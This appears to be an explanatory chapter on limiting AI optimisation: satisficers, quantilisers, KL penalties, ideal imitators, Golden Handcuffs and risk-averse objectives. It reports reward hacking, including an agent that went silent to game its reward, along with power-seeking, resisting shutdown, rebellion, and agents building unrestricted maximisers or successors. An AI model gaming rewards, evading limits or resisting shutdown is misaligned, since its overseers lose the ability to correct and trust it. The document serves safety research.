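If a wrong objective does more harm as optimisation gets stronger, designers could build a weaker optimiser. They wouldn't need to get the objective exactly right, as long as the agent stopped optimising before the objective's flaws mattered. Some designs limit the result an agent aims for, while others limit how far its behaviour can depart from that of a person or model its designers trust.

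### Stopping at good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. For example, the courier software might accept any plan whose expected number of parcels delivered on time is at least eight. Most of these plans are ordinary delivery rounds, but blocking the roads to all other traffic would also qualify, because the rule doesn't limit how the software reaches that number. The rule doesn't rank acceptable plans either, so the software's choice depends on how it searches and breaks ties.

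Capping the utility function has a different problem. Suppose utility stops rising at eight parcels, and the software maximises expected utility. If an ordinary round delivers eight parcels with probability 0.99 and blocking the roads raises that probability to 0.999, the software will block the roads.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a satisficer that can rewrite itself may reach its threshold most easily by becoming a maximiser. One reader gave the example of Sally, a game show contestant who will settle for 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so she would average only 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for 10 and average 9, which meets her threshold.

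If Sally chose her whole strategy in advance, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself, but she would still choose the same strategy as a maximiser. A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to change itself or to avoid changing. It might also build a maximising helper that keeps working after the satisficer's threshold is met.

Satisficing doesn't remove the incentive to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows this with the video game Pac-Man. If a game can end with death, a cherry or an apple, there are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. A maximiser chooses death in two of the six. A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 5 chooses death half the time in four of them and never in the other two. Averaged over the six, both agents choose death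 a third of the time and stay alive otherwise.

Their theorem covers any decision rule that a change of goal can redirect from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Many useful agents will meet this condition because they need to accept new goals. But like Tarsney's result, the theorem concerns possible goals in general, not the ones developers are likely to choose.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantiliser, which limits the means as well as the result. It starts with a base policy, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities the same. With q set to 0.01, the courier software would pick from the best 1% of an experienced driver's choices. Because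 drivers almost never block roads, the software would almost never do so either.

Restricting the choice to the top 1% of actions makes each of those actions 100 times as likely as before and rules out the rest. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The bound holds even if designers don't know which actions are harmful and the utility function is badly wrong.

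MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that quantilising is the best strategy with this guarantee. If another strategy made some action more than 100 times as likely, and all the harm came from that action, the guarantee would fail.

Best-of-n sampling has the same guarantee with q = 1/n. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the answer's base probability. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 100, and developers can do this with any language model.

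Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained small quantilisers on three games with flawed rewards by having them imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In Hopper, the agent controlled a simulated robot that was supposed to stay up and travel forwards, but its reward was how far it leaned forwards. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers did better than the reinforcement learners in all three games, but one clearly did better than plain imitation only in Hopper. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game in which the theory gave them a guarantee.

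### When the quantiliser's bound stops helping

The bound weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If the software quantilises each turn separately with q = 0.01, a particular series of three turns can become a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as under the base policy. A one-in-a-million disaster that requires those three turns could then become certain.

If each decision causes separate harm, the total harm is still at most 100 times the base policy's. But the total can exceed this limit when decisions cause harm in combination. For example, a program might buy or sell one share every minute. Each trade is ordinary, but a million of them could encode a dangerous program, which another computer then runs.

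Designers can restore the bound by ranking complete plans and quantilising only once. But with q = 0.01, this gives only about 8 bits of optimisation on average, whether the plan lasts a minute or a year.

The bound also depends on the base policy. If that policy causes a disaster one time in 100, a bound of 100 times that risk gives no protection. An average can also hide harm. Suppose half of a driver's usual routes do £1,000 of damage and the other half do £1,000 of good, and the software measures neither. The average is zero, so the driver looks harmless. If the fastest routes are all in the damaging half, the quantiliser will do the damage without the offsetting good. Carey proves that if unmeasured effects can be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

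### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty to keep a model close to its base policy, usually because the reward model learns from the base policy's answers and may misjudge very different ones. A simpler method is early stopping, in which developers end training before the proxy's errors outweigh its benefits, ideally when a separate check of quality stops improving. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on their gold score as stopping early.

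A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a quantiliser's limit because it restricts the average departure from the base policy, not the departure for each action. Suppose the base policy takes some action once in a million tries. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 is 4.6 nats from the base policy and can take that action at most once in 10,000 tries. Another policy could take it about 38% of the time and also be 4.6 nats from the base policy.

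The penalty also slows learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some recent training methods drop it for tasks where rules can check the answers. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, removes it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that when a program can verify answers, there is no learned reward model for the penalty to protect.

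Removing the penalty has had mixed results. In *APO* (2025), a model without it did better on a reasoning benchmark for most of training, but then declined while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model was also consistently better on general benchmarks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a weight as small as 0.0001 prevented this. These results suggest that a small penalty can make training more stable, but one this small would do little to prevent reward hacking.

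A penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking may also stop useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary KL penalty prevented hacking but left accuracy within three percentage points of the untrained model's. They also tested a penalty designed to preserve a reference persona, where a persona is the character a model adopts in a particular context. This penalty cut hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and accuracy still improved. The result suggests that what a penalty preserves matters as well as its strength, though the main models in the study were small.

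Other methods restrict how training can change a model. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) allow a model's parameters to change only in directions found in training runs without reward hacking. This delayed the model's use of shortcuts in mathematics problems.

Ackermann and colleagues don't limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, but they steer it away from sharp peaks, where a slight change to the model makes a large difference to the reward. They argue that reward hacking often exploits such peaks, for example when odd formatting gets a judge to accept a wrong answer. Their method did better than a KL penalty in several tests, but they don't show that it would keep a model out of broad regions where the reward is consistently wrong.

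### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Designers usually can't measure how far an agent's behaviour diverges from that of people they trust, so they measure how far it diverges from a model of those people. Suppose a courier firm's drivers never forge delivery records, but a model trained to imitate them gives forgery a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that matches the model exactly, forging one record in 1,000, has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite divergence from the drivers, because they never forge records.

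*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a more worrying result for an ideal imitator, which considers every computable theory of how people act and gives shorter theories more weight. For any theory that fits the drivers' past behaviour, there is another with one added clause, which predicts that after the first snowfall on a 29 February they will do whatever earns the most reward. The two theories make identical predictions until that day, so no earlier data can favour one over the other. The second gets less weight only because it is longer.

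If the clause adds 20 bits (a real one would add more), the imitator gives the longer theory about a millionth of the weight of the original. When the snow falls, an agent can start seeking reward, which adds about 20 bits (14 nats) of divergence once. It can then continue for the rest of its life with almost no further divergence, because the imitator now assigns a high probability to this behaviour.

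More data helps very little. As the record of human behaviour grows, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, now an old language model. In a written conversation, an agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was both the base policy and the student. The agent could diverge from the base policy by a total of either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

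With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half marks, and the agent's silence left room for more of them. The agent used most of the nats needed for this in the first few turns, after which Mixtral also predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent only partly succeeded, but it still used nearly all its allowance on becoming silent. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts, it chose the unoptimised teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

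If one in 22,000 real conversations had such a silent teacher, an agent that imitated only those conversations would be 10 nats from real teachers. Cohen and colleagues doubt that silent teachers are even that common, so the agent was probably closer to the model than to the people the model imitated.

The experiment shows that an agent can use a limited allowance to switch permanently to simple behaviour that people would avoid. But it doesn't test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is far from an ideal imitator and the agents were too weak to plan anything dangerous. Ten nats is also a large allowance, equivalent in best-of-n sampling to picking the best of about 60,000 answers. The most practical lesson for developers is to limit total divergence over a whole conversation or task, because the average per word can look small even after a permanent change in behaviour.

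### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator keeps a set of plausible theories about the people it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these theories assigns. If three theories assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0 to forging a record, the imitator gives it 0, and an agent with any finite limit on its divergence from this imitator can never do it.

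The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any theory in its set assigns to it. This leaves some probability unassigned, which the imitator uses to ask a person for help. If the set includes the correct theory, which it does with high probability under the paper's assumptions, an agent that stays close to the imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people being imitated. The imitator asks for help less often over time.

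Nobody knows how to build a practical version. One might train several models and use the lowest of their probabilities, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could miss the same danger.

### Golden Handcuffs

A later design lets the agent maximise reward nearly all the time and restrains it only in new situations. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which believes that a large negative reward, −L, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and believes it could lose a great deal. Whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or lower, an override hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another program.

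Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent gives a probability p to falling permanently to −1,000. Its expected reward is then at most

(1 − p) − 1,000p = 1 − 1,001p,

which reaches −1 when p is about 0.2%. The mentor therefore takes over even when the agent is 99.8% sure that nothing will go wrong.

The agent also follows a mentor at random times to learn from what the mentor does. The chance of starting one of these periods is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in 100 at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step.

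Their safety theorem covers any event that a short enough program can recognise. If L is large enough, the agent's own optimising will never cause such an event before a mentor has. So if the mentors never forge a delivery record, the agent won't either. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required.

The proof relies on the agent staying open to theories that past data can't rule out, such as the theory that everything will go wrong after the first snowfall on a 29 February. Here, that openness makes the agent hand over control. In the earlier result, the same openness caused trouble for the ideal imitator because an agent could exploit such a theory to start seeking reward.

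No experiments have tested this design, and no computer could run it exactly. Raising L protects against more complicated events, but the proven limit on how often the agent calls a mentor for safety rises in proportion. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may be unable to achieve valuable things that no mentor could. It might also build a successor that lacks its restrictions and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

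An earlier proposal limits the period over which the agent optimises. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent maximises only its reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. Any effect it had on the outside world would come too late to change that reward, so it has no incentive to seek power there. The design does not limit how hard the agent optimises inside the room. It also requires far too much computation to run, and the operator still has to decide whether to act on the agent's advice.

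### Bounded and homeostatic objectives

A homeostatic objective penalises too much of something as heavily as too little, much as the body keeps its temperature from rising too high or falling too low. A greenhouse controller might lose points equal to the square of the error in temperature plus the square of the error in soil moisture. If the air is 5 degrees too cold and the soil is 1 unit too dry, warming the air by a degree gains 25 − 16 = 9 points, while adding a unit of water gains only 1. The controller therefore first corrects whatever is furthest from its target, unlike the restaurant software that spent its whole budget on meals.

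A reader discussing Armstrong's essay suggested an agent whose goal is met only when it expects between 8 and 11 paperclips. Such an agent would not turn itself into a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many.

However, limiting how much an agent tries to produce doesn't necessarily limit how much effort it makes. An agent with a homeostatic objective, such as having exactly ten paperclips, has no reason to make an eleventh. But it still has a reason to become more certain that it has ten, so it might keep recounting them, guard them against theft and stop people from switching it off.

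Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last, so that a misaligned AI would prefer a modest payment to a risky rebellion. Suppose x dollars are worth 1 − e^(−x/100) to an AI. A guaranteed $70 is then worth 0.503, while a 50% chance of even the whole world's wealth is worth less than 0.5. An AI that valued every dollar equally would need at least half the amount it could seize to give up the same 50% chance.

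Paying an AI not to rebel fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. If it expects a 95% chance of winning and a 90% chance of payment, no offer would be large enough. One reader objected that risk-averse AIs would rebel only once people could no longer stop them, so people would get no warning from failed attempts. Forethought replied that people could pay AIs for evidence of misalignment, which would provide a similar warning without the damage.

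### Uncertainty about the objective

An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it, even if it maximises expected utility. Ebtekar and Cohen compare their design with work on this idea, including the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

For example, suppose an agent thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the owner knows which case is true and will block the plan if it is harmful, asking first has an expected value of 8.

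This incentive depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner decides wrongly more than a third of the time, the agent does better by acting without asking. The incentive also disappears as the agent becomes certain of its objective. That does no harm if the agent has learned the right objective, but an agent that misinterprets people's behaviour may become confident in the wrong one.

Developers already use a simple form of continued learning, in which they collect new human judgements during training and update the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues note that this can be expensive. It also corrects the reward model only after the model being trained has begun to produce new kinds of answer, which is too late if one of them does irreversible harm.

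### Whether the limits would last

The designs with the strongest guarantees are the furthest from use. Developers have applied KL penalties to capable language models, including ChatGPT, and early stopping and best-of-n sampling work on models of any size. Carey's quantilisers played simple games, and Forethought called training a quantiliser an open problem. Risk-averse training is still largely a proposal. The imitator that asks for help, Golden Handcuffs and the agent in the sealed room all rely on idealised reasoning that nobody can carry out in practice.

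Competition might lead developers to abandon even a workable limit. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could prevent an agent from reaching the highest levels of performance, and a rival without the limit might win its customers. Developers now use the KL penalty less in reasoning models, which shows how readily they remove a restriction that slows training.

But a limit doesn't always make an agent less useful. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell once optimisation passed a certain point, so a limit set there would have given a better model. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep a limit that prevents failures they can see, but much less reason to keep one that prevents rare disasters, because removing it would seem to improve the product until a disaster happened.

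Forethought argues that risk-averse AIs could be about as useful as other AIs, since an AI can do its job well without wanting to gamble for enormous resources. Misaligned AIs might even be more useful if they were risk-averse, because payment could persuade them not to hold back their abilities. If this is right, competition would put little pressure on developers to remove risk aversion.

An agent might remove the limit on its own optimisation, as Omohundro's argument about self-improvement suggests. MIRI argues that a quantiliser would rarely hand its task over to a maximiser, because doing so would be a bizarre action under a suitable base policy. This is convincing if the base policy imitates courier drivers, but much less so if it imitates AI engineers, because building optimisers is part of their normal work.
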